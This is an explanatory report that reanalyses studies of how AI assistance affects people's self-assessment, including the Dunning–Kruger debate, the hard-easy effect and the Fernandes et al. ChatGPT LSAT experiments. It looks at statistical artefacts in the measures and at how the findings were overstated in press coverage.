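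Every group underestimated its score on average. People who had practised with AI did not simply assume they would do as well without it, because that would have led them to overestimate their scores. But the group without AI also predicted much lower scores than its practice results suggested, so this caution may not have come from knowing that the assistant had helped. People often underestimate themselves on tests where they do well, for reasons unrelated to AI.

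The AI-only group's predictions were 0.40 of a question closer to its scores than the no-AI group's predictions were to its own, but signed errors did not differ significantly across the five groups (F(4, 699) = 1.44, p = .219). Comparing only these two groups would give a t of about 2.1 (calculated here), just past the usual threshold for significance, but the difference would not be significant after correcting for all ten possible comparisons between pairs of groups.

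Average AUC was well above chance in every group and did not differ significantly between groups (F(4, 396) = 0.60, p = .662). This is weak evidence that practising with AI leaves discrimination unchanged, because the study can't rule out a substantial drop. The 95% confidence interval runs from an AUC about 0.14 lower in the AI-only group than in the group without AI to one about 0.04 higher (calculated for this report).

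Six questions are also very few for calculating one person's AUC. If someone gets five right and one wrong, there are only five pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and the AUC depends entirely on how their confidence in the wrong answer ranks against their confidence in the other five. Averaging over about 80 people in each group reduces this noise, but one person's AUC is a very imprecise measure of how well that person tells right answers from wrong ones.

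### People without an AUC

AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it can't be calculated for people who got everything right or everything wrong. In the fractions study, this excluded 303 of the 704 participants, leaving 401. In both the AI-only group and the group without AI, more than half of those excluded had perfect scores (calculated here from the average and spread of the test scores).

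Leaving out people who get everything right can create a difference between groups even when nobody's discrimination has changed. Suppose two groups each contain 50 strong students with an AUC of 0.80 and 50 weaker students with an AUC of 0.60, and only one group can use AI. In the group without AI, 10 of the strong students get everything right and are left out, and the other 90 students have an average AUC of 0.69. In the group with AI, 40 of the strong students get everything right, and the remaining 60 students average 0.63. The AI would appear to have made people worse at recognising their mistakes, but the average is lower only because more of the strong students were left out.

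The distortion can also go the other way. If 40 weaker students copy the AI's answers and get perfect scores, while only 10 strong students do, the remaining 50 average 0.76. Random assignment doesn't prevent either problem, because people drop out of the calculation after the AI has affected their scores.

Participants in Maier and colleagues' study took the test without AI, so the assistant could affect who got a perfect score only through what people had learned. AUC was missing for 44% of the group without AI and 46% of the AI-only group, but the people missing from each group may still have differed. The overall AUC gap between these groups would disappear if the missing people would have averaged 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.81 in the AI-only group (calculated here). AUC was missing for only 35% of the reward group, which had the lowest score and the highest AUC.

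The problem is probably worse when people take the test with a capable AI. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 74% of people will get a perfect score on a six-question test and 36% on a 20-question test. Someone who gets everything right and is sure of every answer has judged their work perfectly, but they won't count towards the average AUC.

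## Why groups with different scores are hard to compare

Giving people an AI usually changes how many questions they get right. This can shift every measure described so far, because they all include the score or depend on it. Signed and unsigned error subtract the score from the estimate, the agreement count and the Brier score tend to improve when more answers are right, and AUC tends to rise with performance. People with and without AI can therefore appear to differ in how well they judge themselves when only their scores differ.

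### Signed error falls as the score rises

Suppose six people take a 20-question test and choose their estimates by tossing a coin, with heads for 10 and tails for 14.

| Score | Estimates of the two people with this score | Signed errors | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 and 14 | +2 and +6 | +4 |
| 12 | 10 and 14 | −2 and +2 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 and 14 | −6 and −2 | −4 |

The estimates have nothing to do with the scores, yet the low scorers appear overconfident and the high scorers underconfident. The correlation between signed error and score is −0.85. It is negative because signed error contains the score with a minus sign:

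change in signed error per extra right answer = b − 1

b is how much the average estimate rises for each extra right answer. When people estimate at random, b is 0, so each extra right answer lowers the average signed error by one question. If an AI raised everyone's score by 3 and they kept estimating at random, their average signed error would fall by 3. The average signed error is the same at every score only when b is 1.

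The same thing can happen to people who know their own ability perfectly. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example that can be worked through with four people, who each have a true success rate of 75% and an average confidence of 75%. The test happens to suit two of them, who get 80% right, and the other two get 70%. The first pair looks underconfident by 5 points and the second pair overconfident by 5, and the correlation between overconfidence and the share of correct answers is −1.

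This is a form of *regression to the mean*. Extreme scores are partly due to luck, and that luck doesn't affect people's estimates, so the estimates tend to be less extreme than the scores. In large groups formed at random, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so this has little effect on comparisons of group averages. It distorts comparisons when researchers group people by score and then use the same scores to calculate the errors in their estimates.

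### The hard-easy effect

Real estimates are better than coin tosses, but they usually rise by less than the scores do. Suppose people's average estimate is 6 plus half their score. On a hard test where they score 8, they estimate 10 and overestimate by 2. On an easy test where they score 16, they estimate 14 and underestimate by 2. An AI that raised their score from 8 to 16 would appear to make overconfident people underconfident, even though they made their estimates the same way both times.

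Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people answering two-option questions were overconfident if they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident if they got more. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) had already summarised 16 of these experiments. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so people noticed when a test was harder. But their confidence fell by only about 0.4 points for each point their accuracy fell (calculated here from the two ranges and the correlation).

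Two of the experiments show how a change in score can easily be mistaken for a change in self-knowledge. In one, people judged whether handwriting samples came from Europeans or Americans. Those who had first studied 10 labelled examples got 71% right, while those who had studied unlabelled examples got 51% right and were much worse calibrated. Average confidence never fell below 65% in any of the 16 experiments, so a group that got 51% right was almost certain to look overconfident, although the training may still have taught people something about the limits of their knowledge.

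The other experiment held the score constant. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. Their expertise made no difference to their calibration.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the effect. Some have blamed how people search their memories for evidence, while others think it is mostly statistical. Juslin and colleagues credit a 1994 article by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu with prompting the argument that random error alone can make the same judgments look both overconfident and underconfident.

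Suppose someone answers questions on eight topics. On three topics they are 90% confident and get 90% right, and on another three they are 70% confident and get 70% right. On the seventh they are 90% confident but get 70% right, and on the eighth they are 70% confident but get 90% right. Their average confidence across all eight topics equals their average accuracy, so they have no overall bias. Yet on the four topics where they are 90% confident, they get an average of 85% right, which looks like overconfidence. On the four topics where they get 90% right, their average confidence is 85%, which looks like underconfidence.

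Juslin and colleagues add that random errors in confidence ratings can go only one way at the ends of a scale. With ratings from 50% to 100%, someone who should say 100% can err only downwards, and someone who should say 50% can err only upwards. The researchers estimated from almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory that these errors had a standard deviation of about 14 points. Errors of that size would produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test where everyone was guessing, and 6 points of underconfidence on a test where everyone answered everything correctly.

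Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove these influences from 17 data sets. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the percentage of correct answers. They corrected for the ends of the scale, and they measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same lucky or unlucky answers did not affect both measures. After these corrections, the fall shrank to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval still included a fall of up to 4.7 points, and they warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

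Whatever its cause, the hard-easy effect is present in uncorrected data. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, concludes from a mathematical analysis that all types of judges will show it in almost all cases. We should therefore expect a smaller bias in a group that scored higher with AI, even if the AI did not improve people's ability to judge their own accuracy.

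Matching groups on their scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because the choice of questions also matters. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 data sets from tests with hand-picked questions with 35 from tests that drew questions at random from a defined subject, such as the populations of all German cities above a certain size. Average confidence was 73% in both, but people got 64% of the hand-picked questions right and 72% of the random ones. Hand-picked questions tend to include more trick questions, where a sensible guess leads to the wrong answer. Even among tests where people got about 65% right, overconfidence averaged 10 points with hand-picked questions and 5 with random ones. A question that tricks people may be easy for a chatbot, and vice versa, so the same test could contain many more trick questions for one group than for the other.

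### Ceilings

On a 20-question test, someone who scores 13 can overestimate their score by up to 7, but someone who scores 19 can overestimate by only 1. Suppose everyone's estimate would miss by 3, too high half the time and too low the other half, except that nobody can estimate more than 20. Estimates from people who score 13 would then average 13, but estimates from people who score 19 would average 18, so the higher scorers would look underconfident only because of the cap.

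| Score | Signed errors | Average signed error | Average unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +3 and −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 19 | +1 and −3 | −1 | 2 |

The maximum possible score makes high scorers look less overconfident and better at judging their own scores, although they are just as uncertain as everyone else. If an AI gets nearly every question right and people copy its answers, they can hardly overestimate their scores. Little overestimation in such a group therefore doesn't show that people could tell which answers were right.

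*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) argues that the limits of the grading scale explain why low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves. In its data, 665 students in Moscow predicted their statistics grade out of 100 halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point for coming within 3 points. The paper models each prediction as the student's actual grade plus random noise, adjusted to stay between 0 and 100. This produces the same pattern without any differences in self-knowledge.

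The ceiling and floor probably don't explain much of this effect in these data, though they can produce it. The average grade was about 40 and the students' prediction errors had a standard deviation of 13 points, so for a typical student the floor was about three standard deviations away and the ceiling more than four. The version of the model that matched the observed curve almost perfectly needed noise with a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, more than twice that of the actual errors. Ceilings matter more when people take a test with an AI that scores 95%.

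### When AI narrows the spread of scores

An AI may help weak performers more than strong ones, which brings their scores closer together. This weakens the correlation between estimate and score even if people judge themselves exactly as before. The formula for a regression line, which Magnus and Peresetsky use to clear up a common confusion about regression to the mean, shows why:

correlation = b × (standard deviation of scores ÷ standard deviation of estimates)

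Suppose people's estimates are 7 plus half their score, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 2. Without AI, scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between estimate and score is 0.71. If AI halves the standard deviation of scores to 2, the correlation falls to 0.45. The slope, b, is 0.5 in both groups, but a researcher might conclude from the lower correlation that people with AI know less about how well they did.

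The difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrinks as well. Without AI, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimates by about 5.1 questions more than the highest-scoring quarter does. With AI the difference is only about 2.5. (All these figures were calculated here, and those for the quarters assume that scores follow a normal distribution.)

A narrower spread can also have the opposite effect, because luck may account for a larger share of the differences in scores. If everyone had a 65% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, independently of the others, their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If nobody could tell whether they had been lucky, estimates would no longer rise with the score, so b would be 0. The lowest-scoring quarter would overestimate by about 5.4 questions more than the highest-scoring quarter (calculated here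 in the same way), a slightly larger gap than without AI. The pattern can therefore become flatter or steeper, depending on why the scores moved closer together.

### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

The *Dunning–Kruger effect* is Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most. They divided people into four equal groups, or quartiles, by test score, and plotted each group's average score next to its average self-estimate. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for a test of logical reasoning. The lowest quartile performed at about the 12th percentile, meaning better than 12% of people, but placed itself at the 68th on average. The highest quartile underestimated itself, but by less.

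Kruger and Dunning explained this as a dual burden. The skills people need to answer correctly are often the same ones they need to recognise a correct answer, so people who lack them make mistakes and also fail to notice.

But the plot would look similar if nobody had any insight into their own performance. Suppose everyone places themselves at the 60th percentile, whatever their score. People in the lowest quartile, whose true average is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by an average of 47.5 points, and people in the highest quartile, whose true average is 87.5, would underestimate themselves by an average of 27.5. This pattern appears whenever people's self-ratings are slightly above average and unrelated to their scores.

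Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that don't rely on quartiles. If regression to the mean explains the pattern, a plot of self-estimates against ability should follow a straight line, with equal scatter at every ability level. If low ability also makes people worse at judging themselves, the scatter should be greater at the low end, or the line should bend. Among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test, the line was essentially straight and the scatter did not differ significantly across ability levels.

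This result may depend on how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the ratings. People rated themselves from 1 to 25 compared with others, and the researchers turned these ratings into IQ scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Hiller (2023) points out in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that a rating of 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Someone who marks 20 out of 25 more likely means they are ahead of about 80% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of 112. If so, the conversion would exaggerate the errors of people at the top and hide some of the overestimation at the bottom. Hiller had not tested this reading of the ratings, but it would explain why even the most able people in the sample seemed to overestimate themselves, when most studies find that such people underestimate themselves.

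In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, compared the two explanations on much more data. They repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies, with 3,515 people answering 20 grammar questions and 3,543 answering 20 logic questions. In their model, people begin with a belief about their own ability and update it by judging whether each of their answers is right. Some of these judgments are mistaken:

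chance of believing an answer is right = (1 − e) × chance it is right + e × chance it is wrong

Here e is the share of judgments that are mistaken. One version of the model gave everyone the same e, and the other gave low scorers a higher one. Low scorers overestimate in both versions, because everyone's estimate moves towards what they expected beforehand. But the version with a higher e for low scorers fitted both data sets significantly better. Quartile averages like those in the original plot could not distinguish the two versions.

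The difference between low and high scorers was small, though. In the best-fitting model for grammar, someone who got a quarter of the answers right would misjudge about 43% of their answers, and someone who got three-quarters right would misjudge about 38%. Letting e vary reduced the model's squared prediction errors by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. (These figures are this report's calculations from the published results.) *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) also found a small effect in two samples of about 3,500 people tested on grammar and logical reasoning. People overestimated themselves by at most 7 to 9 percentile points more than a straight line would predict, and this affected only about 0.2% of people, all of whom scored no better than chance.

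McIntosh and colleagues tested the dual-burden account more directly. Their 151 participants first worked through 48 reasoning puzzles, which measured their skill. They then worked through another 90, rating their confidence after each one, and at the end estimated their performance on those 90. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and error prevented luck on one set from distorting both. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The rank correlation between skill and signed error was −0.57 for estimates of rank and −0.43 for estimates of score.

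Weaker performers' confidence ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the dual-burden account predicts. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures how well people use the evidence they have, was not significantly related to performance (rank correlation −0.13). Weaker performers were also less confident than stronger ones.

McIntosh and colleagues then used a path analysis, which divides a correlation into the routes that might produce it. Almost all of the link between skill and overestimation ran through the performance score, while differences in metacognition slightly reduced it. They conclude that this refutes the dual-burden account. However, signed error is the estimate minus performance, so performance is bound to be a strong route to it. The path analysis therefore does little to explain why people's estimates rise less than their scores. The ratio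 of meta-d′ to d′ is better evidence because it is not calculated from the estimate.

Studies by McIntosh and colleagues and by Jansen and colleagues both found that low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, likewise say that people with high ability find it easier to notice their errors. But McIntosh and colleagues found no sign that low scorers make poorer use of the evidence they have, and Jansen and colleagues did not test this.

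Low scorers often overestimate themselves the most, and they have a harder time spotting their mistakes. But the quartile plot can't show that this difficulty causes the overestimation, and most of the pattern would appear without it. Low scorers may even be less confident than high scorers, but by less than the difference in scores would justify.

### Whether the pattern fits people who use AI

Koch argues that when people judge their competence by work that is partly an AI's, they can become more confident without becoming more able. He calls this "metacognitive decoupling", and rejects the popular claim that AI makes the Dunning–Kruger effect worse by giving people confidence they haven't earned. The Dunning–Kruger effect compares how competent people are with how competent they think they are. People's work normally reflects their competence, but this is less true when AI does part of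 it.

Some evidence shows that AI can improve people's work more than their understanding. Koch reports a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse on a later test without it. These students' scores with the tutor were a poor guide to what they could do alone.

This also changes how to interpret a quartile plot. When people take a test alone, the lowest quartile consists mostly of the least skilled. When people use a chatbot, that quartile may instead contain skilled people who overruled correct advice, or people who asked for help less often. A low score is then no longer a reliable sign of low skill, so overestimation in that quartile would not show that unskilled people lack insight.

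The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. Koch relies heavily on the finding by Fernandes and colleagues that the Dunning–Kruger pattern flattened among people who used ChatGPT. He attributes this to AI giving everyone good work to feel confident about. But a narrower spread of scores or a ceiling on scores can flatten the pattern without any change in how people judge themselves. Koch mentions that researchers dispute how to measure the effect but sets the dispute aside, which is hard to justify when his argument depends on a change in that measurement.

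The argument must also distinguish between the different things people might be judging. If an AI raises someone's score by 3 and they raise their estimate of that score by 3, their signed error stays the same, so the higher estimate does no harm. They make a mistake if they also expect to score 3 more without the AI, or if they overrate the work because it looks better than it is. People who make the first mistake should overestimate their later unaided scores. But in Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment, people underestimated their unaided scores even after practising with the assistant. They underestimated them less than people who had practised alone, as Koch's argument would predict, but not by enough to rule out chance.

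## The law-school test experiments with ChatGPT

The opening case, in which someone estimates a score of 17 but gets 13, comes from the first of two experiments by Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues, most of them at universities in Finland and Germany. They published both experiments in *Computers in Human Behavior*, online in October 2025 and in the February 2026 issue. The figures below come from a preprint of the same work, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025).

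### Study 1 and its borrowed comparison group

In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared on the left of the screen, beside a chat window running GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Participants had to send at least one message per problem, and they could use a button to copy the whole problem and then paste it into the chat. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

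On average, participants scored 12.98 and estimated 16.50, a signed error of +3.52. They all used ChatGPT, so Fernandes and colleagues compared them with the 3,543 people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested on the same problems without AI. That group scored 9.45 and estimated 10.86, a signed error of +1.41. On this comparison, AI users scored 3.5 questions higher but overestimated their scores by 2.1 questions more.

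The two samples also differed in ways other than AI use. Jansen and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and registered their plans in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Fernandes and colleagues used Prolific, another website where people take part in studies for pay. The unaided group made judgments only about the test as a whole, while the ChatGPT users rated 20 separate answers before estimating their total.

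### Study 2 and its own comparison group

For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 new people, half to work with ChatGPT and half without. They promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate came close to their actual score, in case people in Study 1 had simply not tried hard to judge themselves. (In the end, everyone received the full 50 pence.)

| | People | Score | Estimate | Signed error |
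|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | +3.52 |
| Jansen and colleagues, without AI | 3,543 | 9.45 | 10.86 | +1.41 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | +3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | +3.91 |

In Study 2, scores were 3.6 questions higher with AI and estimates were 3.5 higher, so both groups overestimated by almost the same amount. The difference in signed error is −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.7 (calculated here from the published tests and averages). This comparison doesn't show that AI increased overestimation, but an increase of about half a question is still possible. The preprint notes that overestimation was slightly larger without AI.

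The two unaided groups had similar scores, but Study 2's group estimated their scores 2.8 questions higher. AI assistance can't explain this difference, but the website, the year, the bonus or the confidence ratings might. The difference is larger than the 2.1 questions that separated AI users from unaided people in Study 1. If Study 1 had used Study 2's unaided group for comparison, its AI users would have overestimated their scores slightly less than people working alone.

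Study 2 is weakened by uneven exclusions. The researchers excluded 48 people, mostly for finishing too quickly, and 43 of them came from the unaided group. If those 43 had judged their scores correctly on average, including them would have reduced that group's signed error to about +3.2. If they had overestimated by 8 on average, it would have risen to about +4.6 (both calculated here). The preprint's figures for the unaided group also disagree slightly. People who had taken the real admission test before averaged 9.50 and the rest averaged 9.52, which can't produce an overall average of 9.71. The published statistical test comparing the two groups' scores fits 9.71, and an average of 9.52 would only increase the unaided group's overestimation, to +4.10.

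### The title, the announcement and the press

The journal article's title, "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", taken literally, fits Study 2, where people did better with ChatGPT and their overestimation didn't shrink. Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes further by making a causal claim in its headline. It mentions that half the participants worked without AI, but not that these participants overestimated their performance just as much.

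*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) also describes AI as improving performance while "distorting" people's ability to assess it. Koch's diagram of the two studies shows the gap between performance and self-assessment widening under AI, but only Study 1's borrowed comparison group supports this.

ChatGPT may have replaced one kind of mistake with another of about the same size. People who worked alone were judging their own reasoning, while many ChatGPT users were in effect judging ChatGPT. In Study 1, 145 of the 246 participants said they had relied on it heavily. Nobody scored above 16, and 136 people scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's own average of 13.65. Participants also overestimated ChatGPT's score by about 4 questions, and someone who copied most of its answers would then overestimate their own score too.

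Aalto University attributes the overestimation partly to shallow use, saying that most people sent only one prompt per question. Participants in Study 1 sent 11,944 prompts, an average of about 2.4 each per question (calculated here), though a minority of heavy users could have raised that average. About three-quarters of the prompts were close copies of the problem text. Welsch suggests that requiring several prompts might help people judge their own performance, but neither study varied the number of prompts.

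How people saw the chatbot may matter as well. Those who relied on it heavily overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions. The 31 who described it as a partner, saying things like "we did this", overestimated by 5.1. For the 53 who used it to check their own answers, the preprint gives an average score of 10.5, which is impossible because whole-number scores can't add up to 556.5. Their row seems to have been swapped with the smallest group's. If so, they scored 13.3 and estimated 16.3, an overestimate of 3.0. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that these approaches made no difference to accuracy, but on the corrected figures, partners overestimated by about 2 questions more than checkers. That gap may be due to chance, or to the kind of person who chooses each approach.

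### Six measures of the same two groups

Signed error is only one way to compare the groups in Study 2, and which group does better depends on the measure. Everything in the table except AUC was calculated for this report from the published averages and tests.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | +3.82 | +3.91 | No clear difference |
| Unsigned error | about 4.2 | about 5.0 | With AI |
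| Overestimation as a share of the room above the score | 57% | 38% | Without AI |
| Overestimation as a share of the score | 29% | 40% | With AI |
| Average confidence minus share correct | +18 points | +27 points | With AI |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 | No clear difference |

*Unsigned error* measures how far off a typical person is. The figures assume normally distributed errors, as in the folded normal formula. The AI group does better because its errors vary less, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 compared with 4.8. AI users' scores were bunched near ChatGPT's, which made them easier to guess, so the smaller error doesn't mean that AI users knew more about their own results. If everyone had given their group's average score as their estimate, the typical error would have been about 1.9 with AI and 2.9 without.

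Because of the smaller spread, a general warning that people tend to overestimate would help the AI users more than the unaided group. If all the AI users lowered their estimates by 3.8, their expected unsigned error would fall from 4.2 to about 2.6. The same kind of correction in the unaided group would lower it only from 5.0 to 3.8.

The *room above the score* is the number of questions a person got wrong. On average, AI users got 6.69 wrong but estimated 2.87, underestimating their mistakes by 57%. Unaided people got 10.29 wrong and estimated 6.38, underestimating theirs by 38%. These are net figures, because doubting a right answer offsets trusting a wrong one. This measure is useful for planning how much checking to do. A manager who relied on the AI users' estimates would find 2.3 times as many errors as expected, compared with 1.6 times for the unaided group.

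However, this share rises with the score even if the overestimation stays the same. Dividing the overestimation by the score instead reverses the result for the same reason, since 3.8 is a smaller fraction of 13.3 than 3.9 is of 9.7. Neither percentage is evidence that people's judgment changed, because both would differ between the groups even if everyone overestimated by exactly 4.

Unaided people had a clearly larger bias than AI users in their *confidence in single answers*. Their ratings averaged about 75, but they got only 49% of the answers right. AI users averaged about 85 and got 67% right. If people used 0 on the slider to mean a guess among five options, the bias would be about +32 points for unaided people and +21 for AI users, still smaller for the AI group. Unaided people were also much less optimistic about their total than about their single answers. Their average rating implies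 about 15 right answers, but they estimated 13.6, and it is unclear why. For AI users the two figures nearly agree, at 17.0 and 17.1.

*AUC* measures how well confidence could help someone find the mistakes. It was low and almost identical in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 lower with AI to 0.03 higher (calculated here), so a much lower AUC with AI is unlikely. Almost everyone made some mistakes, so hardly anyone was missing from the average, unlike in the fractions experiment. Fernandes and colleagues correctly describe AI users' sensitivity as very low, but it was no higher among people working alone.

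AUC usually rises with the score, so the AI users could have lost some efficiency even with equal AUCs. However, they had not seen all the evidence behind ChatGPT's answers.

The best case for saying that AI did distort self-assessment starts from the hard-easy effect. Groups with higher scores usually overestimate less, yet the AI group scored 3.6 higher and overestimated just as much. In the unaided group, each extra right answer went with an estimate only 0.29 higher, so unaided people who scored about 13.3 would have estimated about 14.7. That is an overestimate of 1.3, which is 2.5 less than the AI users' overestimate. Adjusting for luck in the scores reduces the difference to about 1.9. (These figures were calculated here from the published correlations, assuming a straight-line relationship.)

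AI users therefore overestimated more than unaided people with the same score. But those unaided people were among the best reasoners in their group, in which only 30 of 207 scored 14 or more. With ChatGPT, a score of 13 or 14 was ordinary. Comparing the whole groups is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give people a chatbot, and it shows no increase in overestimation. Comparing people with the same score is more relevant to someone who receives two equally good pieces of work and wants to know which author is more likely to be overconfident.

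### A model of skill, bias and noise

Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which starts with broad assumptions about some unknown quantities and narrows them down using the data. Each person has a hidden *skill*, which determines both their score and their estimate. The chance of answering any question correctly is:

chance of a right answer = Φ(skill)

As before, Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. A skill of 0 gives a 50% chance and an expected score of 10. A skill of 0.84 gives an 80% chance and an expected score of 16. The share of answers that a person is expected to believe are right depends on the same skill, plus two numbers that everyone in their group has in common:

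expected share in the estimate = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

The score and the estimate then vary randomly around these values, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a weighted coin. The model treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more", since some people might have estimated higher if the scale had gone past 20.

Positive *bias* raises everyone's estimate. *Noise* is a divisor, so raising it pulls all the estimates towards 10 out of 20 and makes them depend less on skill. The name is misleading, because more noise doesn't make the estimates more scattered. Skill counts for as much in the estimate as in the score when noise is 1, and half as much when noise is 2. The table gives the middle value and 95% interval for each result.

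| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, Study 1 | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.60) | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) |
| Bias, Study 2 | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.85) | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| Noise, Study 1 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) | 1.78 (1.69 to 1.88) |
| Noise, Study 2 | 1.13 (0.93 to 1.36) | 1.53 (1.18 to 1.96) |

In Study 1, the estimated probability that bias was larger with AI was 99%. In Study 2 it was only 18%, too uncertain to say that the groups differed in either direction. Unaided people rated themselves more highly in Study 2 than in Study 1. The interval for the unaided group moved from around 0.23 to around 0.75, with the two intervals not close to overlapping, and the group's average estimate of its own performance was also higher. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy comes from Study 2's smaller sample, but a smaller sample would widen the interval, not move it.

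In both studies, noise was clearly above 1 without AI and close to 1 with AI. The intervals overlap in Study 2, but the model's estimated probability that noise was higher with AI was only about 2.5%.

These intervals are probably too narrow. The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same bias, so only coin-toss variation can explain why equally skilled people give different estimates. At the average estimates in Study 2, that variation has a standard deviation of about 1.6 questions with AI and 2.1 without. The actual estimates varied more around the line relating them to scores, with standard deviations of about 3.0 and 4.0 (calculated here). Luck in the scores explains some of this excess, but some people are also more optimistic than others, which the model doesn't account for.

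### Whether the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappears

In the model, Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if bias is above 0 and noise is above 1. With AI, they could not distinguish noise from 1, so they conclude that the effect disappears. Elsewhere in the preprint, they say only that AI reduces it. Dolan reports that low and high performers inflated their scores "by similar amounts".

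The averages by score in Study 1 contradict that last description.

| Score | People | Estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower (average 10.82) | 110 | 15.34 | +4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.39 | +3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.40 | +2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.68 | +1.7 |

The lowest scorers overestimated by nearly three times as much as the highest, a significant difference (t(130) = 2.79, p = .006). In Study 2, the lowest group also overestimated more than the highest, by 0.73 standard deviations with AI and 1.42 without.

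The model and these averages don't conflict, because they use different scales. Suppose bias is 0.63 and noise is exactly 1, so that by the model's definition there is no Dunning–Kruger effect. Everyone then overrates their skill by the same 0.63 on the model's scale. Someone with a 40% chance of answering correctly would be expected to estimate 65%, but someone with an 80% chance would be expected to estimate only 93%, because estimates can't exceed 100%. Overestimation measured in questions therefore still shrinks as skill rises. The next table shows the overestimation the model predicts from Study 2's middle values, as calculated for this report.

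| Expected score | Without AI | With AI | With AI if noise were exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +4.5 | +4.6 | +4.9 |
| 12 | +2.9 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| 16 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +2.6 |

As expected scores rise from 8 to 16, predicted overestimation falls by 3.5 questions without AI and by 2.5 with it. So on the scale people used, the model predicts that the pattern is weaker with AI but still present.

A simpler calculation leaves some doubt about even the weakening. In Study 2, each extra right answer lowered signed error by 0.56 with AI and by 0.71 without it. The gap between these slopes is about 1.4 standard errors (calculated here from the published correlations), so it could be due to chance. The AI group's narrow range of scores could also have flattened the pattern.

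Fernandes and colleagues themselves warn of a more fundamental problem, which is that AI may have left people equally skilled yet unaware, rather than removing the Dunning–Kruger effect. A low score with a chatbot does not reliably indicate low skill. For this group, the model's measure of skill is the combined performance of a person and ChatGPT.

A detail from Study 1 supports the caveat. The lowest scorers estimated that they would have solved an average of 11.2 problems without ChatGPT, and the highest scorers estimated 12.2. People are poor at making such estimates, but one might expect a larger gap if the groups had differed much in skill. Since nobody in the AI groups took the test alone, the studies can't show whether the less skilled among them had less insight. The caveat is therefore more convincing than the claim that AI removes the effect.

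Press coverage overstated the finding in different ways. In *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Landymore writes that AI appears to make the effect "even worse", then quotes Welsch saying that the effect vanishes. Aalto University calls the result for AI literacy a "reversal" of the effect. In a true reversal, the most skilled people would overestimate themselves most, but in both studies the highest scorers overestimated least.

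### People who rate their AI literacy highly

At the end of the session, ChatGPT users in both studies filled in a questionnaire called SNAIL, short for "scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". Its 31 items ask people to rate their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. Fernandes and colleagues found that people with more AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. The result rests mainly on technical understanding, which had these correlations with the other measures:

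| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Estimate | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Score | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average confidence | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| AUC | −0.10 | −0.21 |

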